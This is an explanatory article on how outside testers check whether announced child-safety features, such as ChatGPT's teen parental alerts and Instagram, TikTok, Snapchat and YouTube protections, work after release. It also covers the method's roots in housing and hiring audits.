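# Outside tests of whether announced safety features work after release

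## What it means to test a safety feature from outside

Outside testing of safety features means checking whether a protection that a technology company has announced works in the product people use. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the August announcement of a teenage version of its chatbot, OpenAI said that parents who link their account to a teenager's will "receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reported that a tester posing as a 13-year-old used a newly linked account to tell ChatGPT about past self-harm and a wish to go further. The conversation lasted 15 minutes, and no alert arrived.

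The notification is a safeguard, a product feature or technical measure that a company says prevents or reduces a harm. OpenAI's sentence about it is a safety claim, a public statement that a safeguard exists and does a particular thing. The tester used a test account, which a tester runs and sets up to look like a certain kind of user, in this case a 13-year-old with a parent linked to the account. This was a black-box test, meaning that the tester could see only what went into ChatGPT and what came out, not the code, the data or OpenAI's internal records.

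### What "it works" can mean

Asking whether a safeguard works can mean asking whether the released product includes it, whether it acts as described when it should, or whether it reduces harm among users. Reports often merge these questions. The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* describes a 2025 test of Instagram in which child safety groups and researchers put 30 of 47 teen safety tools under the single heading "substantially ineffective or no longer exist". It also reports that Meta, Instagram's owner, disputed the result by pointing to what teenagers now see.

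Whether a feature exists is the easiest question to settle, because one sighting is enough. The full results of the ChatGPT tests are in *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its testers got no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, but they got four on other accounts that they had used for weeks of crisis conversations, which shows that the feature exists. The new accounts alone could not have shown this, because testers would also get no alerts from a broken feature or from one whose conditions for sending an alert had not been met.

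To judge whether a feature works as described, a tester needs the description, especially the trigger condition, meaning the circumstances in which the safeguard should act. A condition such as "limited high-risk situations" gives a tester little guidance on what to test. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) is more specific: Instagram notifies parents who use its supervision tool if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period. A tester can perform those searches, though people could still disagree about how many count as "repeatedly" and how long a "short" period is.

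Testers learn of some conditions only after the test. While reviewing a draft of the ChatGPT assessment, OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it has since added this to a help page. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation, but its note doesn't give a count for either group. The counts matter because a missing alert is evidence against the alert feature itself only if the account had passed the three-hour mark. Before then, it reveals a set-up delay, which parents would still want to know about. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

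Outside testers also have to decide which settings to use. The American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default 80% confidence threshold instead of the 99% it recommends for public safety work. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, favor testing under actual conditions of use. That seems right for a consumer safeguard, because most families will never open the settings page.

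Testing whether a safeguard reduces harm is harder, because that depends on what happens outside the product. Even if the ChatGPT alert had arrived every time, a parent would still have to see it, work out which conversation it referred to, and respond in a way that helped. Typed prompts can't show whether alerts help, because the invented teenager has no parent to respond and no danger to escape. To learn what alerts do for real families, someone would have to compare teenagers who have them with similar teenagers who don't, and follow both groups long enough to detect any difference in injuries or treatment.

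A safety feature's effect also depends on how many families use it. Parental controls do not help most families because people do not understand or adopt them, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which predates the tests. If one family in ten linked accounts (an invented figure), even a flawless alert would not help nine teenagers in ten. A correct alert could also do harm. One character in the test scripts is a 14-year-old whose mother is dead and whose father is abusive. If the feature alerted that father, it would pass a test of its behaviour, but nobody could call the outcome good without knowing what he did next.

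Outside tests come closer to measuring harm when the output is itself harmful. If a chatbot gives self-injury instructions to a tester posing as a 13-year-old, the tester can object without a follow-up study. But the test only measures how often the feature fails on the tester's prompts, and real teenagers type other things. Black-box tests can therefore show whether a safety feature exists and how it behaves, but seldom whether it reduces harm.

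### What more access reveals

A black-box test can show that no alert came but has trouble showing why. Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes, since only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any. But the accounts that produced no alerts were also on ChatGPT's free tier, while those that did were paid, so an outside tester cannot tell which difference mattered.

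With partial access, a tester sees some of the code, data or records. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Reddit, a discussion site that published its ranking code but kept one portion secret to stop spammers from exploiting it. Outsiders could read the published part of the ranking rule, which they couldn't have seen by using the site, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Investigators ended up feeding data into the code and watching the results, which is close to black-box testing.

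Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors have full inside access at the leading AI companies, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They note that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products. An auditor with full access could look up what makes OpenAI's system flag a conversation and what happened to each flag. The auditor could then tell whether the detector missed a conversation or caught it but the alert stalled at a later step. But company records end at about the point where the parent opens the message, so even this auditor would need other evidence to determine whether anyone was safer.

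### Paired testing in housing and jobs

Activists and social scientists developed the basic method decades before platforms existed. In November 1953 and March 1954, the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan sent testers to 27 rental firms in New York. A Black tester or couple asked a broker for a specified type of apartment, and after they left, a white tester made the same request. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, traced the method to this study, which came about twenty years before the government research that Sandvig and colleagues treat as its beginning.

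Later researchers tightened the procedure by giving both testers in a pair similar incomes and household details, usually randomising the order of the visits, and having each tester report without talking to the other. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the technique nationally. About 300 Black and 300 white testers shopped for advertised homes in 40 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979). The Supreme Court upheld such tests as an enforcement tool in 1982.

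Researchers studying hiring adapted the method to written applications. British researchers used fictitious applications to study racial discrimination by employers in 1970. In an American study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the signals of race. The supposed Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) explains that researchers run audits because people give socially acceptable answers to survey questions about discrimination. A company has much the same reason to give acceptable answers when asked about its own safeguard.

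In a housing test, the standard is how the white tester is treated, and the Black tester should be treated the same way. A test of a parental alert usually has no such comparison, so testers judge the feature against the company's own claim. A vague claim makes the test weaker. When a feature depends on age, testers can make a paired comparison by running the same script on a teen account and an adult account.

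Job audits can also miss discrimination by stopping too early. Of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Most stopped at the callback, but substantial further discrimination occurred after it. Vecchione and colleagues call this the "thin slice" problem. Like a callback, an alert is an early, countable event that stands in for the outcome people care about. The US National Academies noted that paired testers in housing studies will miss a policy that puts one group at a disadvantage if the firm applies it uniformly, because both testers meet the same policy. Similarly, an alert that works the same way on every linked account could pass every test while doing nothing for teenagers whose parents never linked one.

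### Five designs for online platforms

Sandvig and colleagues adapted the audit to online platforms. They were worried about discrimination by search engines and recommendation systems, but their five audit designs cover most of the methods outsiders have since used to test safeguards.

The most direct outside test is the code audit, in which researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Companies protect their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers as well as researchers. Even with the code, researchers often can't tell how a system will behave, because the same code can behave well on one set of inputs and badly on another.

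In a user survey, which the paper calls a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what they saw or have them share their searches and results, without interfering with the platform. This captures real use, but memory is unreliable. In other fields, comparisons of reported with measured behaviour have shown error rates as high as 50%. Software that records the screen solves the memory problem, but researchers still lack experimental control, so any pattern they find has several possible explanations.

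In a scraping audit, a researcher uses a script to send a platform repeated requests, then studies the replies. A journalist at The Atlantic found 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix this way. This method suits public information but is of little use for testing a feature that appears only to a logged-in 13-year-old.

Test accounts do reach such features. In what the paper calls a sock puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, which gives the researcher a great deal of control over who each user appears to be. It also means deceiving the platform, and in 2014 the paper expected trouble under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers. It concluded that the design would seldom be practical and favoured recruiting volunteers or paid crowdsourcing workers to carry out the same tasks by hand. It acknowledged that it seemed absurd for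 the law to forbid a program from doing these tasks while allowing a person to do them on a researcher's instructions.

In the ChatGPT tests, which fall somewhere between those last two designs, a small team posed as teenagers on invented accounts. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that a small team could produce enough data. That doubt is reasonable for discrimination, which is found by comparing two rates, but testing a safety claim can take much less data. If a company says that an alert will go out in a given situation, a few clear failures are evidence against the claim, although measuring how often the alert fails takes far more work.

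### Who runs the tests

Academics can in principle publish either result, and they usually want to measure how common a problem is. HUD says that results from housing research are deliberately not made directly available for enforcement, to protect the research's claim to objectivity. Journalists have less reason to publish a pass, because a safeguard that works is rarely news. Netflix did not object to The Atlantic's count, perhaps because it was free publicity for a system the company was proud of. A firm with nothing to hide might agree to an audit for the same reason.

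Campaign groups want a failure they can act on. "The whole purpose of the testing program is to generate evidence" of discrimination, a former lawyer for the American realtors' association said in the Los Angeles Times' *Use of Housing Bias Testers Seen as Powerful Yet Controversial Tool*, calling that evidence "extremely powerful". Courts repeatedly accepted the method, despite the housing industry's argument that private groups could not sue on the word of testers who did not really want a home. The ChatGPT testers are also campaigning. They want OpenAI to pause marketing the teen product and keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it is safe. But they also have an interest in being lenient, because makers of some of the products under test help fund the work, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which asserts complete editorial independence. The assessment did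 credit ChatGPT with a pass for refusing explicit sexual roleplay.

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, gives the example of a regulator that needs to know whether a platform's measures against illegal content work as the platform claims. A failed test gives the regulator grounds to act, while a pass lets it spend its time elsewhere. Officials can still be reluctant to run tests themselves. In 1978, a decade after the Fair Housing Act, American housing officials used data from local fair housing groups instead, partly because some people regarded testing as harassment.

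Rival companies also count as outside testers. Competitors' complaints helped reveal that American Airlines had rigged its flight-booking system to show its own flights first.

A tester's motive matters less when others can check the work. Common Sense Media shows companies its findings before publication and considers their factual corrections, but does not let them approve the text. The three-hour linking rule came to light through this process. The rule weakened part of the testers' evidence, and parents learned something about the alerts that OpenAI's help page had not included.

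## Turning an announcement into a pass-or-fail test

Other people can check a test only if the testers have written down what the feature should do, and when. Testers usually start from the company's announcements and list each claim separately, along with the condition that should trigger the feature and the response they expect. They then set up test accounts, act out a scenario that meets the condition, record the screen, and grade the result against the expected response.

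Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (September 2025) illustrates these steps well because an appendix gives the scenario and result for every feature. It is also the source of the BBC's 30-of-47 figure. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, published it with several partners. Arturo Béjar, who led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later became a whistleblower, ran the first tests. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University, joined him for the second round. The advocacy groups want new child safety laws, but Cybersecurity for Democracy endorses no legislation and did not help write the passages about it.

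### Collecting the claims

Finding the announcements takes work. Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, gathered 1,952 press releases and 376 help and safety pages that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta had published from 2019 to 2024. They kept the 271 that mentioned young people, online safety and a technical feature, and found 81 more by following links. Two coders went through these 352 documents, copied out the passages describing a safety feature, and noted whom each feature covered and who controlled it. They also merged features that went by different names, reducing 124 initial labels to 30 kinds of feature. For example, Meta's technology for detecting a user's age and YouTube's request for proof of age both became "age verification".

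The companies wrote much more about some risks than others. About 31% of the mentions concerned what young people see, and about 3% concerned who can get onto the platform. A test built from announcements will have the same emphasis and will leave out protections that a company never promised.

Béjar started from Meta's dated list of safety announcements for teenagers and parents, which had 53 entries. The testers wanted features that users could reach through Instagram's interface and whose effects a tester could observe. They left out two entries because testing them would have meant uploading harmful material, and four because they mainly concerned privacy or choosing content, which left 47 entries.

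Cybersecurity for Democracy warns in the report that these entries are press releases, not a list of tools now in use. Meta had dropped some of the features, and some entries only describe changes to an older tool. One entry, from December 2024, announces that Teen Accounts were coming to the European Union and adds no feature. Three others, from 2020, 2021 and 2024, concern search protections for self-harm or eating disorders, and all three failed in much the same way, because a misspelled or half-typed search got past them. If Meta had announced those protections once instead of three times, the same app would have had two fewer failures. The headline figure of 64% is therefore a share of announcements, and nobody knows the corresponding share for Instagram's working protections.

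### Claims that can fail

An announcement can be tested only if it makes a claim specific enough to fail. Meta's *Protecting Our Community from Abuse on Instagram* (2021) says that Instagram will show a stronger warning the first time someone tries to post an offensive comment. Previously, the first attempt brought a milder warning, and the stronger one appeared only if the person kept trying. A tester can check the change by trying to post one plainly insulting comment and seeing which warning appears.

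Meta's *Updates to How We Protect People on Instagram From Abuse* (2022) reports that people with more than 10,000 followers who turned on Hidden Words, a filter for offensive language, saw on average 40% fewer comments that might be offensive. Testers can't check this claim with new accounts, because they would need popular accounts, a count of offensive comments with and without the filter, and Meta's definition of "offensive".

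Much of the language that Ma and colleagues criticise falls between these two. Readers often cannot tell whether a feature has launched. Meta described its nudity protection for messages as "rolling out globally", but warned on another page that it might not be available in the user's location. The feature runs in the background with no permanently visible switch, so a tester may not be able to tell whether an account has it.

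Conditions also change without notice. In 2021, TikTok made accounts private by default for ages 13 to 15. By 2025 it described the same default for everyone under 18, without mentioning that this was a change. A tester using the older page wouldn't expect a 16-year-old's account to be private by default. Sometimes the company never states the condition. Meta gave examples of "potentially suspicious behavior" by adults, such as a young person having recently blocked the adult, but no rule. Claims about results can be just as hard to test. YouTube promised that a new classifier would remove twice as many predatory comments, but didn't say how many it was already removing.

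A failed test is weaker evidence when the announcement is vague about when a feature should appear. Meta said that Instagram would show a reminder once a teenager had spent more than 10 minutes on one part of the app late at night. A tester can meet that condition, apart from some doubt about when "late" begins. Another reminder would suggest a new topic to teenagers "in certain countries" who had been looking at the same type of content "for a while". Fairplay's testers spent 45 minutes to an hour on a topic and saw no suggestion. They reported both reminders as impossible to trigger, but the first result is much stronger evidence, because Meta could answer the second by saying that an hour was too short or the country was wrong.

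Ma and colleagues did not test any features. They looked for bad practice, so their work does not show what share of the 352 documents is too vague to test. Two of the six authors are expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing some of these platforms, which is a reason to check the team's reading of the quotations against the companies' own public pages.

### Accounts, scenarios and recordings

The Instagram testers set up accounts for three kinds of user. The teen accounts had a stated age under 18 and kept every default setting. The testers used them as a curious teenager would, one who might try to get around a restriction but meant no harm. The second type of account represented a supervising parent, and the third a hostile user, usually a stranger, who was trying to reach or harass the teenager. The testers varied whether the hostile user was an adult or another teenager, whether the two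 accounts followed each other, and whether the accounts were public or private. These details affect how to interpret a result, because a restriction on strangers can work as intended and still not stop a bully in the same class.

For every feature the testers then wrote a scenario, specifying the accounts to use, the condition that should set the feature off and the response they expected. Four of their scenarios, simplified, looked like this:

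| Announced feature | What the tester does | Expected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time reminder (2024) | Stays on one part of the app for over 10 minutes late at night | A suggestion to close the app | Nothing |
| Protected searches (2020) | Searches for self-harm with a typing error | Links to help and no search results | Suggested accounts that promote self-harm |
| Caption warning (2019) | Writes abusive text | A prompt to reconsider | Nothing in March, a prompt in July |
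| Limit on tagging (2021) | Tags a teenager who does not follow the tagger | Instagram blocks the tag | Worked as described |

Béjar tested in March 2025, then worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy on a second round in June and July. Fairplay describes the second round as independent verification, despite his involvement. The testers used iPhones with the latest version of Instagram and kept screen recordings and screenshots. Recordings matter because the app keeps changing, and without dates the caption warning's two results would seem to contradict each other.

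The testers checked the teen accounts immediately after creating them and again two weeks later, since Instagram's recommendations depend on what a user has already done. In the second round, they used new accounts to search for self-harm material, which the search protections should have stopped. Those accounts later received suicide, self-harm and body-image recommendations across the app. This sequence shows one safeguard's failure contributing to another's. It doesn't show what Instagram recommends to a teenager who never searches for self-harm material, although these accounts did receive some sensitive content before the searches.

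### A failed filter and a working approval request

The anti-bullying filter, Hidden Words, is harder to assess than it first appears. Meta's list describes it as a way to filter message requests, messages from people outside the recipient's connections. For Teen Accounts, Meta promised that the strictest version would also filter comments. In *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* (Hendrix, 2025), Béjar says he began with the worst comment he could think of, a sexist insult combined with an instruction to commit suicide, and expected it to set off every system. When one teen test account sent similar words to another as a message, they arrived with no filtering or warning.

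According to the Associated Press' *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises*, Meta replied that it never intended the tool to filter all messages, only message requests. *Hide Messages and Comments You Don't Want to See*, a guide from the British online safety charity SWGfL, supports Meta on this point, stating that the filter does not apply to messages from friends or people the user follows. Fairplay's account of the test leaves out whether the recipient followed the sender. If the recipient did, the message never met the trigger condition, and its delivery is a false failure, a result that counts against a safeguard that was not supposed to act.

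Meta's answer doesn't explain the results for comments, though. Hidden Words covers comments, as SWGfL's guide confirms, yet an abusive comment from the testers stayed visible and drew no warning. The testers also tried the separate feature that prompts people to reconsider a hurtful comment. They posted "you are so ugly and stupid", an example from Meta's 2019 announcement, and no prompt appeared. This is the best evidence in the anti-bullying tests, because Meta can hardly argue that a phrase it chose as an example falls outside the trigger condition.

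In January 2024, Meta said that parents using its supervision tools would get a prompt to approve or deny changes to their child's default settings. The testers controlled both the teen account and the parent account, so they could watch the whole exchange. The feature passed, because changing a setting required the parent's approval. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters also lists it among the features that worked as advertised.

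This feature was easier to build as well as to test. Instagram only has to detect a changed setting, while an insult filter has to judge language. The testers still complained that neither the parent nor the teenager was told the risks of a public account, and that a teenager could open a second account on the same phone without it appearing in the parent's tools. Both are reasonable concerns for a parent, but Meta's announcement had not promised to address either.

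### Red, yellow and green

Under its written rules, Fairplay grades a feature red if it no longer exists, or if someone can get around it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. A yellow feature works as described but reduces harm without preventing it, does nothing for the wider community, or is off by default. A green feature must work, prevent harm, benefit the community and be on by default.

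| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Fairplay says that nine of the 30 red features could not be triggered and seem to have been discontinued, and that another 20 were easy to evade, which leaves one red grade unexplained. Features that could not be triggered deserve a separate grade, because their status is less certain than a red grade suggests. The caption warning seemed equally inactive in March but appeared in July. Fairplay lists Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, as apparently removed, but Meta told the BBC that it had moved such tools into other features.

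Three minutes is an arbitrary limit, but it suits the search protections. A teenager who types "hurry myself" instead of "hurt myself" isn't trying to evade anything, and a protection that fails on a typing error will fail often. Horwitz ran a similar test on Instagram, which had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", and a teen account found anorexia-related content when he removed the space. The limit suits warnings less well. The testers found that an abusive sentence set off the caption warning in July, while a version with altered spelling and a Spanish slur did not. A determined bully has no need to disguise the words, because the warning only prompts people to reconsider. A better test would be whether the warning appears when someone writes an ordinary insult in anger.

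The larger problem is that the colours mix up whether a feature works with whether it is well designed. Under the written rules, a working feature cannot be green if users must switch it on. A block button could never be green, however well it worked, because nobody wants an app that blocks people by default. Fairplay does not seem to have followed the rule consistently. Only two of the seven time features worked as described, and two got green, so the activity dashboard must have got green even though Fairplay's own table classes it as "user activated".

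Default settings matter, but a parent deciding whether to rely on a feature needs a different answer from a regulator deciding whether a company told the truth. A 2026 audit of four platforms separately assessed whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to the Social Science Research Council.

Regrading the Instagram features only on whether they work would improve Meta's results somewhat. Yellow features do what Meta described, by Fairplay's definition, so they would pass along with the green ones, for a total of 17 out of 47. Setting aside the nine that never triggered would leave 21 failures, a few of which would need another look. One entry, which must be red by elimination, covers Meta's announcement of a button for resetting recommendations. The testers tried the "not interested" option instead and noted that they had not tested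 the reset.

### What the test left out, and Meta's reply

Fairplay states that it did not measure how often teenagers meet harmful content or unwanted contact. A test scenario can show that a stranger is able to reach a teenager, but counting how many do takes large surveys of users or the company's own data. By the second round, Meta had closed a gap in the messaging restrictions. The report nevertheless suggests that tens or even hundreds of thousands of risky interactions may have taken place while the gap was open, though nothing in the tests supports such a number.

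Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative", and "dangerously speculative" is a fair description of that passage. According to the Associated Press, Meta also objected that the testers had graded many tools on what they wanted the tools to do instead of what Meta had promised. Its example was the option to hide a comment by hand. The testers agreed that this worked as described, but criticised it for leaving the job to the victim and not asking for a reason. The objection is sound for that feature and for much of the yellow group. It does not apply to the comment warning that failed on Meta's own phrase, or to the blocked searches that a typing error can unlock.

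Meta also responded that teenagers placed in these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, but its statement gave no figures. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't contradict the test results, because Fairplay tested whether individual features worked. Private accounts could reduce unwanted contact overall while the insult filter does nothing.

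Horwitz saw internal Meta documents in which safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content, and so could not reliably avoid promoting it to teenagers. Staff also acknowledged that Meta was slow to update its blocks on search terms used by potential child predators. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had since dealt with the search problems by combining a new automated system with human input.

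## Test accounts on four social platforms

The 2025 tests covered only Instagram. In the next round, Arturo Béjar, Lexie Matsumoto, Cybersecurity for Democracy co-director Laura Edelson and two others tested 86 youth safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and Screens' podcast interview with Edelson, *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work*, credits all five with the resulting report, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. The Cybersafety Research Center, run jointly by New York University and Northeastern University, published the report in June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, an American child safety group that campaigns against the platforms.

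Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy also ran the 2025 tests, so the new results are not an independent check on the old ones. But the New York Times repeated many of the new tests and got the same results, according to its story, reprinted in The Star as *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds*.

The researchers again started from the companies' press releases and safety pages. They set up teen accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and adult accounts with ages over 25. They tested from December 2025 to June 2026 on up-to-date iPhones and Android phones. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, a Hungarian summary of the study, stresses that they used no modified apps or special tools, only actions any user can take on the screen. According to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features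 don't work, report claims*, they acted out three situations: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a restriction, and a malicious adult trying to reach a teenager.

For each feature, they asked whether it worked as the company described and whether a child could realistically find and use it. A feature passed only if both answers were yes. Unlike Fairplay's colour grades, the new categories let readers consider the two questions separately.

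### Missing, broken and buried

Of the 86 features, 35 passed and 51 failed. The researchers called nine of the failures "missing" because they could not trigger them even by following the company's description. They called another 34 "broken", meaning that the feature existed but defeated its own purpose or was trivially easy to get around. Twelve of the broken features were also "buried" under layers of settings or too hard for a child to configure. The remaining eight failures worked but were buried.

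In *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, Duffy reported for CNN that more than half of the protections don't work as advertised. That figure includes the eight buried features, which do work as advertised once someone finds them. Judged only on whether they work, 43 of the 86 features passed, 34 failed and nine never appeared. A parent willing to spend an evening in the settings menu could use the eight, but most children will never benefit from them.

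Even the 34 may include features that do what the company announced. The researchers also required a feature to "demonstrably protect against harm", and i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online* explains that they counted some failures "by design" as well as faults that ordinary quality checks should have caught. Their example of a failure by design is a break reminder with a snooze button, which may protect poorly but isn't malfunctioning.

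| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Total | 86 | 51 | 59% |

These counts come from Horváth and match the percentages that Duffy printed, but a chart in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives Instagram 20 failures and YouTube 10. The chart's failures total 50, while the accompanying article says 51, so the chart is probably wrong.

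The failure rates are a poor basis for ranking the platforms. The test covered only 11 Snapchat features, so changing one grade would move Snapchat's failure rate by nine percentage points. Horváth also points out that the platforms carry different risks. Snapchat, for example, has disappearing messages and location sharing, and a count of working features does not measure how dangerous those are.

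Results varied by type of risk. Features meant to govern how users treat each other, such as anti-bullying prompts, all failed on every platform that offered them. Only about a third of the tools against compulsive use passed.

### How the safeguards failed

All four companies say they block searches for dangerous content and direct children to support resources. Many of the safeguards that failed rely on a list of blocked terms, according to Northeastern University. On TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, a user could get around the restrictions by slightly changing a search term, for example to "eating disorser". Adding that spelling to the list would fix one gap, but no list can cover every misspelling, and some pro-anorexia communities misspell words on purpose to avoid filters.

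Search suggestions made the problem worse on two of the platforms. When a teen account began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram, the app offered deliberately misspelled alternatives, so a child did not need to know to misspell the term. After a teen account on TikTok searched for material about eating disorders and self-harm, the app suggested "how to pretend to eat your food" and "razor blade skin", neither of which the testers had typed. Both apps could have passed a test that entered only the obvious terms and checked for a help page.

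TikTok fixed part of this after the researchers reported it. When a Times reporter tried a teen account in late June, the harmful search suggestions were gone. But after a few searches about dieting, the page of suggested content filled with young women showing off their collarbones and congratulating themselves for not eating.

The researchers passed YouTube's search restrictions but failed its redirection to support resources, because a child could click away from the help screen and continue to the content. YouTube says a teenager who does this still sees only material rated safe for their age, which is plausible given that the search restrictions passed. The remaining disagreement is about whether a child should be able to skip a help screen.

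Teenagers can also skip the reminders to take a break, immediately on Instagram and YouTube and after five seconds on TikTok. When a teen account on YouTube reached a 60-minute limit on short videos, the app offered a link to change the limit and an option to "ignore limit for today". Meta and YouTube say that these features work as intended and that children cannot dismiss the limits their parents set. This is a fair defence of reminders, which people expect to be able to ignore, but a weaker one of a feature called a limit, because parents will expect it to stop the videos.

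The gaps in Snapchat's contact rules are more serious. In 2023 the company said that teenagers needed "several mutual friends in common with another user" before they could appear in that person's search results or friend suggestions. Using adult accounts, the researchers found teen accounts by searching by username, and could then send them friend requests. Times reporters could still do this nearly a month after the researchers had told the company. The 2023 statement, as the Times quotes it, has no exception for people who know the username.

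The researchers also found that an adult account could send messages to a teen account along with a friend request. When the teen accepted, all the earlier messages appeared without warning. It is less clear that this breaks a promise. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site, lists Snap's rule that direct communication requires "mutual acceptance". If the teen could read nothing before accepting, the rule held in a narrow sense, even though the adult could send messages before the teen accepted.

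Snap also says it warns teenagers when someone it believes is outside their network tries to connect. The warning may come with the request rather than after it, or Snap's software may have taken the two test accounts for acquaintances. A screen recording of the whole exchange would show whether the teenager got a warning at any point.

### What worked

Instagram's default of making new teen accounts private passed, as did TikTok for Younger Users, a version of the app that opens automatically when someone signing up gives an age under 13. Children can watch videos there but cannot search, comment or send messages. Edelson's main lesson was that safe defaults work very well. For the youngest users, Edelson also favours removing a risky service over building "a fence or a guardrail around it".

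Neither feature depends on analyzing language, so a misspelling can't bypass it. The same is true of the parental approval request that passed in 2025. The researchers registered only one TikTok account as under 13, but one is enough to see which functions are missing.

But both protections depend on the age the child enters. If a child gives an age under 13, TikTok stops them from trying again with an older age on the same device, but a child who lies the first time never gets the restricted version. Parents who want these protections therefore need to make sure the account has the child's real age, as Edelson also recommends in the interview with Children and Screens.

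LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) summarises research which found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. The companies' replies to the 86-feature study fit that pattern. YouTube cited its parental controls and said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. Parents' confidence is not evidence that the tools work. The study doesn't show whether they work either, because the researchers did not test any feature that needs a linked parent account.

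### Disputed trigger conditions

The researchers read hundreds of company statements. Matsumoto told the Times that the statements included phrases such as "We make it difficult" without describing the measures. Meta says the testers sometimes got the trigger conditions wrong. It also called the study "fundamentally flawed", but its replies about individual features are more useful than that general complaint.

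To test Instagram's prompt to rethink a hurtful comment, the testers posted swear words and "no body likes you" in comments between teen accounts. They saw no prompt and graded the feature as missing. Meta replied that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the commenter and the author of the post follow each other. If these two accounts followed each other, the software was working as designed. The same exception could explain why Meta's own example of an insult didn't trigger the prompt in 2025, which would make that result weaker evidence than it seemed.

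The result still counts against Meta's safety claim, because a parent reading the 2021 announcement of the stronger comment warning would not guess that mutual followers are exempt. The exemption is also large, because teenagers who know each other from school often follow each other. The testers could check the software by posting the same comment from two accounts, one that mutually follows the post's author and one with no connection to them.

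Meta has a better case on the screens that are supposed to cover sensitive posts. The researchers saw none, even on posts they considered potentially problematic, and Meta replied that perhaps no sensitive content had appeared in their feeds. Anyone would understand that a warning screen appears only on posts that need one, so Meta isn't relying on a hidden exception. But Meta decides what counts as sensitive, so the researchers' opinion of a post can't show that it met the condition for a screen. The grade should have been "not tested" unless they had a post that Meta treats as sensitive.

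Testers could check Instagram's warning screens without uploading anything harmful. If they see a warning screen on a public post while using an adult account, they can look for the same post from a teen account. If the post appears there without the screen, that would be a clear failure. If it doesn't appear at all, Instagram may be hiding it from teenagers, which would be a stronger protection than the screen.

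The third dispute is about messages between teenagers and adults. In 2021 Meta said that Instagram restricts adults from starting private conversations with teenagers who don't follow them. Instagram blocked these conversations in the tests, but the researchers called the protection "compromised" because a teenager can write first to an adult they don't follow, and the adult can then reply freely. Meta answered that a teenager who writes first wants to connect.

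The published claim gave readers enough information, since it covers only conversations that adults start. Engadget removed the feature from its story for this reason, noting that the researchers themselves acknowledged in the study that it was working as intended. The researchers object to the design, and their objection has some force. The Times reports that Instagram also prompted teen accounts to connect with unknown men. When the app has suggested the adult, a first message from the teenager is weaker evidence that the teenager independently wanted to connect. Someone intent on abuse could also persuade a teenager to write first.

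### A few accounts and millions of users

Companies also object that a few scripted accounts cannot represent their users. The fullest version of this argument is in Snap's *Our response to The Heat Initiative/ParentsTogether Action Report* (2026), an open letter dated 29 June. The letter responds to a report about what a 13-year-old sees on Snapchat, not to *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. The two reports are easy to confuse because the Heat Initiative had a part in both, and news outlets were covering *Broken, Buried, or Missing* on the day of Snap's letter.

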